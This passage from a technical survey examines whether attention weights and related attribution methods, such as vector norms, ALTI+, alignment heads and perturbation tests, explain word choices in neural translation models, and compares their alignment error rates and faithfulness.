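Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the end-of-sentence token, whose value vector has length 0.02, and 0.1 to *dich*, whose value vector has length 1. The end-of-sentence token then contributes a vector of length 0.018, and *dich* contributes one of length 0.1. If all the weight had gone to *dich*, its contribution would have had length 1. So the head adds little from the source, and most of what it adds comes from *dich*, even though the end-of-sentence token has nine times the weight. The residual connection adds this small vector to the decoder's state,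 so the information from the prefix passes through nearly unchanged. The weights have to sum to one, so a head can't assign zero to every token, but it can get nearly the same effect by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

The choice of token seems arbitrary. In one of five training runs with different random seeds, the final punctuation mark had the near-zero vector instead. Zenkel and colleagues had already blocked attention to the end-of-sentence token throughout training, and in their model the attention weight gathered on the final punctuation mark. This fits the idea that the model learns to use some uninformative token for this purpose.

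If this account is right, words with a large weight on these tokens should depend more on the prefix. To check, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used their noise-based measure of the split between source and prefix. The source's contribution is the variance of the target word's probability over $N$ runs with different noise on the source:

$$C_S(y_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( p_n - \bar{p} \right)^2$$

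Here $p_n$ is the word's probability in the $n$-th run and $\bar{p}$ is the average. The noise has a standard deviation of 1% of each embedding's length. In the main example, the prefix contributed heavily to "gentlemen", and a gradient-based saliency map attributed the word mostly to "ladies". The word "by" depended on "begin", and "for" on "thanking". The first of the three pieces of the surname *Burtone* depended almost entirely on the source, while the later ones also depended on the pieces before them. The words that depended strongly on the prefix also had large weights on the final tokens.

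The same pattern appears in the counts by part of speech over the whole test set. They give the share of words with more than half of their attention on the final tokens:

| Part of speech | Share |
|---|---|
| Adpositions (such as "by" and "for") | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5% |

Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe the words most likely to align this way as those whose form depends most on context. In English, for example, a verb often determines which preposition follows it. This description fits the figures better than their conclusion that function words are the most likely to align this way, because determiners and auxiliaries are function words too and have some of the lowest shares.

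They then set the weights on the final tokens to zero when reading the alignment, without changing the model, and took the highest remaining weight. AER fell from 47.7% to 39.3% on the output side and from 29.8% to 23.5% on the input side. GIZA++, a statistical aligner built on the IBM models, scored 21.0% on the same data. The drop in AER shows that the model gives some weight to the right source word even when most of the weight is on the final tokens. But zeroing those weights discards the evidence that the source hardly mattered for a word such as "gentlemen", whose link to a German word then looks as reliable as the link for a word the model took from the source.

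### Weighting by vector length

Kobayashi and colleagues deal with the final tokens without masking them. A head's output is a sum of transformed encoder vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(h_j), \qquad f(h) = (hW^V + b^V)W^O$$

They measure the length of each term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(h_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. In the example above, this gives *dich* a larger score than the end-of-sentence token, without having to know in advance which tokens to ignore. To combine heads, they add the vectors from position $j$ over all heads and take the length of the sum. If two heads contribute opposite vectors, these cancel, as they do in the model.

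Using vector lengths instead of plain weights lowered the best output-side AER from 47.7% to 41.4% and the best input-side AER from 29.8% to 25.0%. The lengths can also help to choose a layer, but only on the input side, where the layer with the longest vectors had the lowest AER. On the output side, the layer with the longest vectors had an AER of 83.0%. Choosing a single head this way is riskier. On the input side, it gave an AER of about 24% to 26% in four training runs and 77.5% in the fifth.

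Ferrando and Costa-jussà also weight each head by how sensitive the predicted word's probability is to that head's value vectors. This weighting lowered the input-side AER by 2.7 points but barely changed the output-side AER.

Vector length measures what one attention step adds to the decoder's state better than the raw weight does. It still ignores direction, so a long vector counts in full even if the other vectors in the sum cancel it. It also covers only one layer and starts from the encoder's vectors, which already contain information from several words.

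### Tracing source and prefix through the layers

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) addresses these gaps with ALTI+, a method that assigns a share of the decoder's final state to each source and prefix token.

The method first splits the output $\tilde{y}$ of each attention block into a sum of parts $T_j$, one for each vector that enters the block, plus a bias. The residual connection counts as one of the inputs. Then it scores each part by how close it is to the whole:

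$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|\tilde{y}\|_1 - \|\tilde{y} - T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|\tilde{y}\|_1 - \|\tilde{y} - T_k\|_1)}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part that points away from the output gets a score of zero, however long it is. In a cross-attention block, the scores of the encoder vectors and of the residual sum to one, which gives the split between source and prefix for that block.

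ALTI+ computes scores for the whole model by multiplying the block scores along each path from an input token to the output and adding up the products. For example, in a model with a single decoder layer, the encoder vector at *dich* might have a share of 0.3, the one at *herum* 0.1, and the residual 0.6. If the encoder built the vector at *dich* half from *dich* itself, and the vector at *herum* one fifth from *dich*, the share of the word *dich* is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.17$. The source as a whole has a share of 0.4 and the prefix 0.6. With more decoder layers, part of the residual's share also belongs to the source, because earlier layers have added source information to the decoder's state.

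Ferrando and colleagues applied this to a German-English model and to a multilingual one. In the German-English encoder, 41% of each final vector came from the token at the same position, and in the multilingual encoder just over 47% did. By this measure, when a word is aligned to an encoder position, more than half of the vector there comes from other tokens. They also confirmed the role of the end-of-sentence token, finding that in almost every decoder layer, a larger weight on it went with a larger share for the residual.

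The split between source and prefix can reveal hallucinations, which are translations detached from the source. Ferrando and colleagues induced them by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix. They kept the cases in which a reasonable translation became almost completely wrong, and found that the source's share dropped sharply. The share was also lower for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. They suggest that the model may come close to hallucinating when the prefix is in a language it has seen little of, but say this needs more research. The first result would be more convincing with natural hallucinations, because the experiment changed the prefix, whose influence it was measuring.

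ALTI+ can't explain why the model wrote "around" rather than "about". It stops at the decoder's final state and leaves out the last step, which turns that state into probabilities, so it gives the same shares for every word in the vocabulary. Gradient-based saliency maps can explain such a choice because they start from the probability of a particular word.

### Adding a layer for alignment

Another approach is to train an extra component only for alignment. Zenkel and colleagues added an attention layer on top of the decoder and, keeping the translation model fixed, trained the layer to predict the next target word a second time. This training needs no marked alignment links. The layer has no residual connection around its attention, so its prediction has to come from a weighted sum of source vectors. On German-English, output-side AER was 66.5% for the average of all the original attention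 weights and 31.5% for the added layer.

Because the target word is known, they then adjusted the attention weights to make it more probable. Starting from the new layer's attention weights, they took three steps of gradient descent, changing only those weights, which lowered AER to 26.6%. Starting from random weights instead gave 65.9%, and different random starts led to different alignments. This casts doubt on reading the optimized weights as *the* reason for a word.

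Chen and colleagues add a similar module but train it to reproduce their merged input-side alignments. Its merged alignments had an AER of 15.4% on German-English, compared with 17.8% for GIZA++ in their setup. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019) instead trains the translation model's own cross-attention to match alignments.

### When a better aligner explains less

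The studies of Kobayashi and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà, and Ferrando and colleagues used the same language pair and the same hand-aligned test set, so their scores can go side by side. All are AER in percent, from the best layer:

| Method | Output side | Input side |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Vector lengths | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Weights with final tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
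| Masked, with heads weighted by influence | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| ALTI+ scores for one cross-attention block | 38.8 | – |
| GIZA++ (no translation model involved) | 21.0 | 21.0 |

GIZA++ has the lowest error, but it explains nothing about the Transformer because it doesn't use the model's internals. It would produce the same links for a given sentence pair whichever system had written the translation.

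Moving from output-side to input-side weights gives the largest improvement in the table, but it makes the weights worse as an explanation. The model computes the input-side weights for "around" in the step after it writes that word and uses them to predict "you", so they can't have influenced the choice of "around". Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore use output-side weights for their main analysis, despite the higher AER. In their view, a low input-side AER mostly shows how well the model can match its own input word to the encoder's vectors.

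The added layers have a similar problem. Removing the alignment component from Zenkel and colleagues' system or from Chen and colleagues' does not change the translation. The component extracts information that the model's vectors contain, but the decoder may never have used it.

The ALTI+ result is better in this respect because the scores come from the step that produced the word and account for what the attention block added. But 38.8% is the score for one cross-attention block, so we can infer little from it about the full attributions that ALTI+ computes through all the layers. Even a lower score could not settle the question, because AER measures plausibility.

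The better aligners are still useful for tasks that need accurate links, whether or not those links explain the model. Chen and colleagues tried their alignments in a system that inserts translations from a dictionary while it decodes, which only works if the system can identify the source word it has just translated. From German to English, input-side weights raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 33.7 to 34.3. The added module raised it to 34.8.

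### Decoder-only translators

Large language models without cross-attention process the source as part of a longer prompt, and averaging their attention weights gives poor word alignments. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which revisits Koehn and Knowles's challenges for such models, averaged the weights over the 32 layers of a fine-tuned translator. For *Heute gehe ich in den Park*, the tokens of "Today, I'm going to the park." all tended to attend to the same German token, *in*.

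One reason may be that most heads do something other than align, and an average mixes them all together. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the heads that matter most for translation into three groups: source heads, which attend to source words; indicator heads, which attend to cues in the prompt such as a language name or a colon; and positional heads, which spread their attention evenly.

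Recent work therefore looks for the few heads that align tokens. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found such heads in every language model they studied. These heads were a small fraction of the total and were largely the same across language pairs.

Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, applied this to Gemma 4, an open-weight model. Their system translates speech while the speaker is still talking, so it must check whether a draft word depends on something the speaker has not finished saying. They place the source at a known position in the prompt. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, links source words to translated words in sample translations, and they score all 336 attention heads by how often the highest weight within the source falls on the linked word. They keep the best eight heads for each language pair. During translation, the system accepts draft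 words from left to right and stops when the source word with the highest weight lies too far beyond the speech received so far.

From English to German, the eight heads together identified the marked source word for 90.4% of tokens, compared with 68.5% for all 336 heads. Using all the heads left translation quality nearly unchanged and added only about a tenth of a second of delay. Fuxa and Macháček chose the eight heads for their agreement with an outside aligner, so the 90.4% measures plausibility, as a low AER does.

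The weights on the source no longer sum to one, but their total is still not a reliable measure of how much the source mattered. On average, draft words gave 17% of their attention to the source and 81% to the rest of the prompt, including the translation so far. These are raw weights, and a large weight can have little effect, as with the end-of-sentence token. Reading the 81% as the prefix's influence would require checking the value vectors.

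There is better evidence that the alignment heads matter: when Liu and colleagues removed them, translation quality fell sharply, while removing other heads at random made little difference. This shows that the model needs these heads to translate, but not that a given link explains a given word. An older paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), gives a reason for caution about single links. It describes a head that attends to the matching word in another language but does not always directly make the corresponding output word more likely. The paper suggests that later layers may have to process the head's output first.

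In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied how attention heads help four models resolve ambiguous words from context. The average attention a head gave to a relation between tokens did not necessarily relate to how well the model performed. They suggest that training leaves models with redundant heads. If so, a head can show a clear link from "around" to *herum* while other heads supply the same information, and we can't tell from the weights alone whether the model would have written "around" without that head.

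## Testing whether attention weights explain a prediction

One way to test whether attention weights matter to a prediction is to change them by hand and rerun the rest of the model. If a decoder still outputs "around" after someone moves the weight from *um* and *herum* to *dich*, the original position of the weight can't be the whole reason for the word. In 2019, this kind of test started a dispute over whether attention explains the predictions of classifiers. The arguments in that dispute only partly apply to translation.

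### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that run an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, over a text in both directions to get one vector per word. The models then predict a label or an answer from the attention-weighted average of these vectors. The tasks included judging movie reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions. Jain and Wallace left sequence-to-sequence models for future work because they believed interpretability matters more often in classification than in translation.

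Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction faithfully, different weights should lead to a different prediction. One of their examples is a negative movie review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The model emphasized "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They then found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was", and the score was still 0.01. In their view, "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

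To find such weights, they kept the rest of the model fixed and looked for a new distribution $\tilde{\alpha}$ far from the original $\alpha$. With a single alternative, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical ones to about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities. For classification, Jain and Wallace allowed the prediction to change by a TVD of at most $\epsilon = 0.01$. For many texts, the search found attention weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. Randomly shuffling the weights also often made little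 difference to the prediction, and in the example review the median change over many shuffles was 0.006. The main exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as diabetes, where moving the weights changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few highly indicative words determine the prediction in those cases.

They also compared the weights with two other measures of importance: the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and the change in the output when they left a word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Average agreement across datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leaving words out. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

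This last result suggests that much of the problem lies in the encoder. The score of a two-class model depends on a weighted average of one number per position, $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the evidence in the vector at position $j$. Suppose the LSTM has already spread the negative evidence across the whole review, so that every $v_j$ lies between −4.7 and −4.5. Then any weights give a score of about 0.01. The word "waste" may still make all these numbers negative, because moving the weight to the vector at "was" doesn't remove "waste" from the input.

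Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, also blame the gap between words and vectors. Training a network to classify texts does not require the vector at each position to stay similar to the word there. They changed the model or its training, for example by adding each word's embedding to its LSTM vector, penalizing the distance between the two, or making the model also predict masked words. They report that these changes make attention more credible as an explanation. They also consider it a good sign when predictions change with the weights, because fewer explanations then fit the same prediction.

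### Does an alternative discredit the original?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They wrote that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that weights can be *an* explanation without being the only one. A two-class model reduces a movie review, which averages 179 words in the dataset, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings give the same result. Jain and Wallace had also chosen alternative weights separately for each text, while a real model must compute the weights for every text with one set of parameters, and they had not shown that any trained model would produce their alternative weights.

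Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several checks and ran them on the two-class tasks. In one, they trained the model with equal attention weights on all words. On two news datasets, this barely changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, which fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets, since attention can't explain much in a model that does almost as well with equal weights. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

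Another check is to retrain the model with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary without any attempt to change them. They varied a great deal for hospital notes of patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less striking than they look. The weights were fairly stable for short movie reviews.

They then trained a whole model to copy the original's predictions while using different weights. For each text, the loss was

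$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model, $b$ the original, KL another measure of the difference between distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training pushes the weights apart. This worked, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. On long movie reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an average divergence of 0.405 between their weights. Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this settles much, because a model that has to copy another's mistakes may end up exploiting the same patterns in the data.

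Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights would be useful to a simpler model, one that processes each word separately and averages the results using weights from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
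| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best or nearly the best guides on every task, so they tend to pick out informative words. The copying model's weights were poor guides on three of the four tasks. But these results are weak evidence about faithfulness, because the copying model used its odd weights to make its predictions. Those weights therefore describe its attention step as accurately as the original weights describe the original model's.

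Whether an alternative weighting discredits the original depends on what someone claims the original shows. The alternative refutes the claim that the review got a low score because the weight fell on "waste" and not elsewhere. It is nearly irrelevant to the claim that the model needed the word "waste", which is better tested by deleting the word. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the alternatives should worry anyone who wants one true explanation from attention, and Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

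### Weightings that must give the same output

For some inputs, alternative weights are certain to exist. An attention head outputs $\sum_j \alpha_j u_j$, where $u_j$ is the vector from position $j$. Changing the weights by $\delta_j$ leaves the output exactly the same, and keeps the total weight at one, if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j u_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j = 0$$

If the vectors have $d$ dimensions, these are $d + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns. They always have a nonzero solution when $n > d + 1$. Softmax weights are all positive, so adding a small enough multiple of this solution keeps them positive, and infinitely many weightings produce the same output.

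*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) derives this condition, building on *On Identifiability in Transformers*. In a two-class model, only one number per position affects the score, so $d$ is effectively 1 and any text of three words or more has alternatives. A typical translation model has 64 dimensions per head, and most sentences have fewer than 66 tokens, so the condition does not guarantee exact alternatives for most sentences. It does apply to speech, because the encoders that Papi and colleagues studied produce 25 vectors per second, and a recording of about three seconds is therefore long enough for a head with 64 dimensions. A translation model can also produce the same word when the head's output has changed, as long as that word remains the most probable.

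Naim and Asher propose removing the part of the weights that can't affect the output. For example, suppose three positions have the one-dimensional vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 2. Their difference is a multiple of (1, −2, 1), and removing the component in that direction turns both into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Weights that give the same output then have the same representation. Using Wiegreffe and Pinter's set-up, Naim and Asher report that original and alternative weights with the same predictions also matched after this step, within numerical precision.

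The result need not be a probability distribution, although they also argue that it always is. In this example, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), which sum to one but include a negative number. The method can show that a difference between two heatmaps had no effect, but its output is less useful as a heatmap. In the example, a head that put all its weight on the middle position appears to have used all three equally.

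### Changing the weights in a translator

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the test to a sequence-to-sequence model, an LSTM they trained to translate German into English. As the model translated a test set, they changed the attention weights at each step and checked whether it would still choose the same word. They restored the original translation before moving to the next step, so that a change at one step couldn't affect later ones.

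One sentence was *und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen* ("and we want to make ..."). When the model wrote "accessible", most of its attention was on *verfügbar* ("accessible" or "available"). Moradi and colleagues took all the weight off *verfügbar* and put the most on *alle* ("everyone"), and the model still wrote "accessible".

They counted how often this happens, separating function words such as "the" and "of" from content words such as nouns and verbs. They tried three ways to produce weights that contradict the original ones, and four others to learn how sensitive the model is. These are the shares of words that stayed the same, leaving out one of the four:

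| Weights at the step | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a new top position | 33% | 6% |
| Equal on all positions | 53% | 11% |
| Top position removed | 52% | 15% |
| *At least one of the three above* | *68%* | *21%* |
| Top position only | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight unchanged, others equal | 86% | 86% |
| Zero on all positions | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude from the 68% and 21% that attention weights can't reliably explain a translator's decisions. Both figures are minimums, because a thorough search would find contradictory weights for more words. Their conclusion also assumes that a decision shouldn't have several contradictory explanations, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute. Equal weights are only a mild contradiction, since in the example, which has ten tokens including the full stop, they would leave a tenth of the weight on *verfügbar*.

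Attention weights seem to explain the model's predictions of content words fairly well. Removing the position with the highest weight changed 85% of these words, and keeping only that position preserved 83%. So the vector at that position was usually necessary and usually sufficient at the step where the model wrote a content word.

Function words more often stayed the same when attention was changed, probably because the prefix already made them likely. The words that stayed the same most often include *'t* (96%), which follows "don" or "can", and *'s* (95%). Some content words also often stayed the same, such as "bit" (88%) and "states" (73%), perhaps because "a little bit" and "united states" are common phrases. This agrees with the later finding that Transformers generate many prepositions while attending mostly to an end-of-sentence token whose vector is close to zero.

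The prefix alone does not account for function words, though. When all attention weights were set to zero, only 9% of function words were preserved, all of them commas. This somewhat overstates the need for the source, because the decoder never received an all-zero context vector in training and may respond to it erratically. But keeping the top weight and spreading the rest evenly over the other positions preserved 86% of function words, compared with 71% for the top position alone, while content words gained only three percentage points. It seems that function words need a rough summary of the source as well as the prefix, and that many different weightings can supply it. If so, the top position explains little about why the model wrote "of" or "the".

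The model still predicted the end-of-sentence token in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier work in which some decoder units tracked the translation's length, and they advise against using attention to explain why a translation stopped too early.

The "accessible" example is hard to interpret because *alle* is right next to *verfügbar* and the encoder reads in both directions, so the vector at *alle* may contain enough information about *verfügbar* to produce "accessible". The decoder's state also includes context vectors from earlier steps, so some information about *verfügbar* may have arrived before the weights changed. Deleting *verfügbar* from the German, while keeping the prefix "and we want to make this material", would help show whether "accessible" depends on it. If "accessible" disappeared, the original link to *verfügbar* would correctly identify the source of the word,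 even though the model didn't need the weight at that position. If "accessible" stayed, the prefix and the other German words would be enough to produce it.

### Comparing attention with the effect of removing sound

Papi and colleagues compared unmodified cross-attention weights with saliency maps. Their speech models transcribe English and Italian and translate between them, and the largest has 878 million parameters. To make each map, they blanked random groups of similar elements in the spectrogram (a picture of the sound's energy by time and frequency) 20,000 times, keeping the prefix fixed. Making the maps for the smallest model took about 27 hours on one processor. Transcribing the same recordings took two and a half minutes and also produced the weights, so they would be a much faster substitute if they matched the maps.

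Attention weights explain a prediction only partly. For the two larger models, the best correlations between cross-attention and the saliency maps ranged from 0.49 for translation from Italian into English to 0.63 for English transcription. Papi and colleagues describe this as attention accounting for 49–63% of the input's relevance, or about half, but a correlation is not a proportion. The usual way to convert it to one is to square it, which gives the proportion of the variation in one set of scores that a straight line through the other can predict. Here that is 24% to 40%.

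Even these smaller figures measure how similar the patterns in two maps are, not shares of relevance, and one of the maps is only an estimate. Papi and colleagues rescale each token's saliency map before comparing it with attention, so the correlation can't be used to detect tokens that hardly depended on the recording because the prefix already determined them.

The correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with saliency maps for the encoder's output should also be squared, which gives 27% to 56%. Papi and colleagues attribute the increase over the input maps to context mixing. The increase was largest in the English-only model, where the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.75 with attention averaged over all layers. For translation from Italian into English with the smaller multilingual model, the correlation rose only from 0.49 to 0.52.

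The comparison is reasonable but imperfect. The input maps come from blanking each group of sound elements with a probability of 0.5, and the output maps come from zeroing each encoder vector with a probability of 0.7. Both changes give the model inputs unlike its training data, and it may react differently to each, so some of the increase could come from that instead of from mixing. The increase is also a difference between two correlations, so it doesn't measure how much information moved between positions.

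A deletion test gives more direct evidence. Papi and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the recording in steps of 5% and measured how quickly the transcription got worse, with a score near 100 as the best possible. For the English-only model, the results were:

| Ranking | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Saliency map with one score per time step | 52.9 |
| Saliency map with time and frequency | 91.3 |

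Cross-attention assigns one weight to each moment, so it can't separate the frequencies that carry speech, mostly below 2,000 Hz, from the rest of the sound. Reducing the saliency map to one score per time step creates the same limitation and lowers its result by 38.4 points, from 91.3 to 52.9. The fair comparison for attention's 41.2 is therefore 52.9. Even this comparison may favor saliency, because both its scores and the test rely on blanking parts of the recording.

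Attention weights provide a quick but imprecise estimate of which moments of a recording affected a model's prediction. This can save time if someone then checks the estimate by removing those moments. Some methods for language models fit attention weights to the measured effects of removing parts of the input.

### Teaching another translator with attention maps

Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simple model has a counterpart in translation. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, used eight methods to extract maps from trained translation models, called teachers. Each map gives a score to every pair of a source token and a target token. They then trained new models, called students, on 220,000 sentence pairs per language pair, and inserted the maps into the students' attention. In the version that worked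 best, the student multiplies its own attention scores by the map before applying softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} \odot E\right)V$$

Here $E$ is the map, rescaled to values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The idea is that a better map of how the teacher connects source and target should help the student more. These are BLEU scores for translation into English, with maps from a teacher of the same size inserted into the student's encoder:

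| Map | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |

Attention weights and value zeroing (the measure of context mixing from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*) did far better than the other methods. The next three methods all use gradients. This looks like a strong result for attention, since several gradient methods are standard alternatives to it.

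But the gains are implausibly large for a better training signal. They are this large because Nourbakhsh and colleagues compute the maps from the reference translation and give them to the student during the test as well as in training. They call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank the methods. For *Schaue um dich herum.* and "Look around you.", the map would have four columns, one for each English token, and a good one would connect the second column to *um* and *herum*. The student would thus have the length of the reference translation and much of its word order before generating anything. This problem also affects the ranking, because a method can score higher if its maps reveal more of the reference translation.

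This is more worrying because the largest gains came from inserting the maps into the encoder's self-attention, which connects source tokens with each other. A map between source and target tokens has no natural meaning there. It does in cross-attention, but there the maps mostly made translations worse. With German, attention weights left the translation score almost unchanged at 25.6 when the student multiplied its own attention scores by them, and lowered it to 15.7 when they replaced those scores. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that when a student produces a different word from the reference, its output no longer lines up with the map, whose columns follow the reference. They also suggest that the encoder helps because it makes information about future target words available to the whole sentence, which is close to describing a leak.

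Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran two controls with German. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0, and nearly diagonal maps lowered it to 21.6. So the student doesn't benefit from just any extra matrix. But neither control contains information about the particular translation, so they can't rule out a leak.

In another version, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations instead of human ones, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. Attention again helped, raising the German score from 54.6 to 75.4. But the attention maps still came from the translation the student was trying to predict.

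Attention maps may also help the student most for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate Transformer to reproduce each kind of map from the source and target sentences. The better it recovered the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token, the more that kind of map helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. They conclude that students benefit most from maps that a Transformer can imitate. This favors maps made by a Transformer's own attention. The comparison is also uneven, because the attention maps average all layers while most of the gradient maps use only the first.

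Attention was also less reliable with a larger, multilingual teacher, which put much of its attention weight on the last source token. With German, adding the teacher's attention maps to the student's scores gave a BLEU of 25.0, slightly below the 26.1 without a map. Multiplying the scores by the maps gave 39.0, and value zeroing reached 51.4.

Another useful control would give the student links from an outside aligner such as GIZA++, computed from the same source sentences and reference translations. These links would contain information about the answer but none about the teacher. If they helped the student as much as the teacher's attention did, the gain from attention would not be evidence that it explains the teacher's translations.

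## Making the alignment a latent variable

Changing a trained model's attention weights often leaves its output unchanged, partly because the model blends the source vectors before making a prediction. A designer can instead treat the alignment as a latent variable, as the IBM models do. The model then makes a separate prediction from each source position and averages the predictions, so we can calculate exactly how much of a word's probability came through each position. It is less clear whether that calculation explains the word in terms of the source sentence.

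### Averaging predictions or averaging vectors

Deng and colleagues describe both kinds of model with the same two parts. One part assigns a weight $\alpha_j$ to each source position $j$. The other, $f$, takes the decoder's state and a source vector and gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. Let $z$ be the aligned position, written as a vector with a one at that position and zeros elsewhere. Its expected value $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is then the list of weights, and the two models are

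$$p_{\text{latent}}(y) = \mathbb{E}[f(x, z)_y] = \sum_j \alpha_j \, f(x, z{=}j)_y, \qquad p_{\text{soft}}(y) = f(x, \mathbb{E}[z])_y$$

The latent alignment model runs $f$ once for each position and averages the resulting probabilities, whereas soft attention averages the vectors first and runs $f$ once. Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018), in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, point out that the two models can have identical parameters. They differ only in whether the weights go inside or outside the softmax that produces the word probabilities.

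Suppose a decoder has written "Look" as its translation of *Schaue um dich herum.* and puts a weight of 0.5 on *herum* and 0.5 on *dich*. To keep the arithmetic short, let "around" and "you" be the only candidates for the next word. The vector at *herum* gives "around" log-odds of +4, and the vector at *dich* gives it −2, where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "around" divided by that of "you". As probabilities, these are 0.98 and 0.12. The latent model averages them:

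$$0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.55$$

If the log-odds depend linearly on the source vector, soft attention averages the log-odds instead. The average is +1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

In the latent model, a position with a weight of 0.5 can add at most 0.5 to a word's probability, however strongly its vector favors the word. To give "around" a probability of 0.9, the model must either move weight from *dich* to *herum* or make the vector at *dich* predict "around" too. With soft attention, the model can instead make the evidence at *herum* strong enough to dominate the blend.

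The weights of 0.5 are the prior alignment, because the model computes them before it has a word. If the next word is "around", Bayes' rule gives the posterior for *herum*:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.55} = 0.89$$

If the next word is "you", the same calculation gives *herum* 0.02 and *dich* 0.98. The prior is the same in both cases, but the posterior depends on the word. Soft attention makes only one prediction from the blended vector, so it has no separate terms from which to compute a posterior.

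### When the two models agree

The two calculations give the same answer if all the weight is on one position, because then there is nothing to average. They also agree if $f$ is linear in $z$. Deng and colleagues bound the difference by how far $f$ is from linear. Fix a word $y$ and treat its probability as a function of the weights. If the curvature of this function (the largest absolute eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives) never exceeds $c$, then

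$$|p_{\text{latent}}(y) - p_{\text{soft}}(y)| \le c$$

The proof expands the function around $\mathbb{E}[z]$. The first-order term averages to zero because $z - \mathbb{E}[z]$ does. The second-order term is at most $c/2$ times the squared distance between $z$ and $\mathbb{E}[z]$, and that squared distance is at most 2 because both vectors have nonnegative entries that sum to one. The function's expected value therefore differs from its value at $\mathbb{E}[z]$ by at most $c$.

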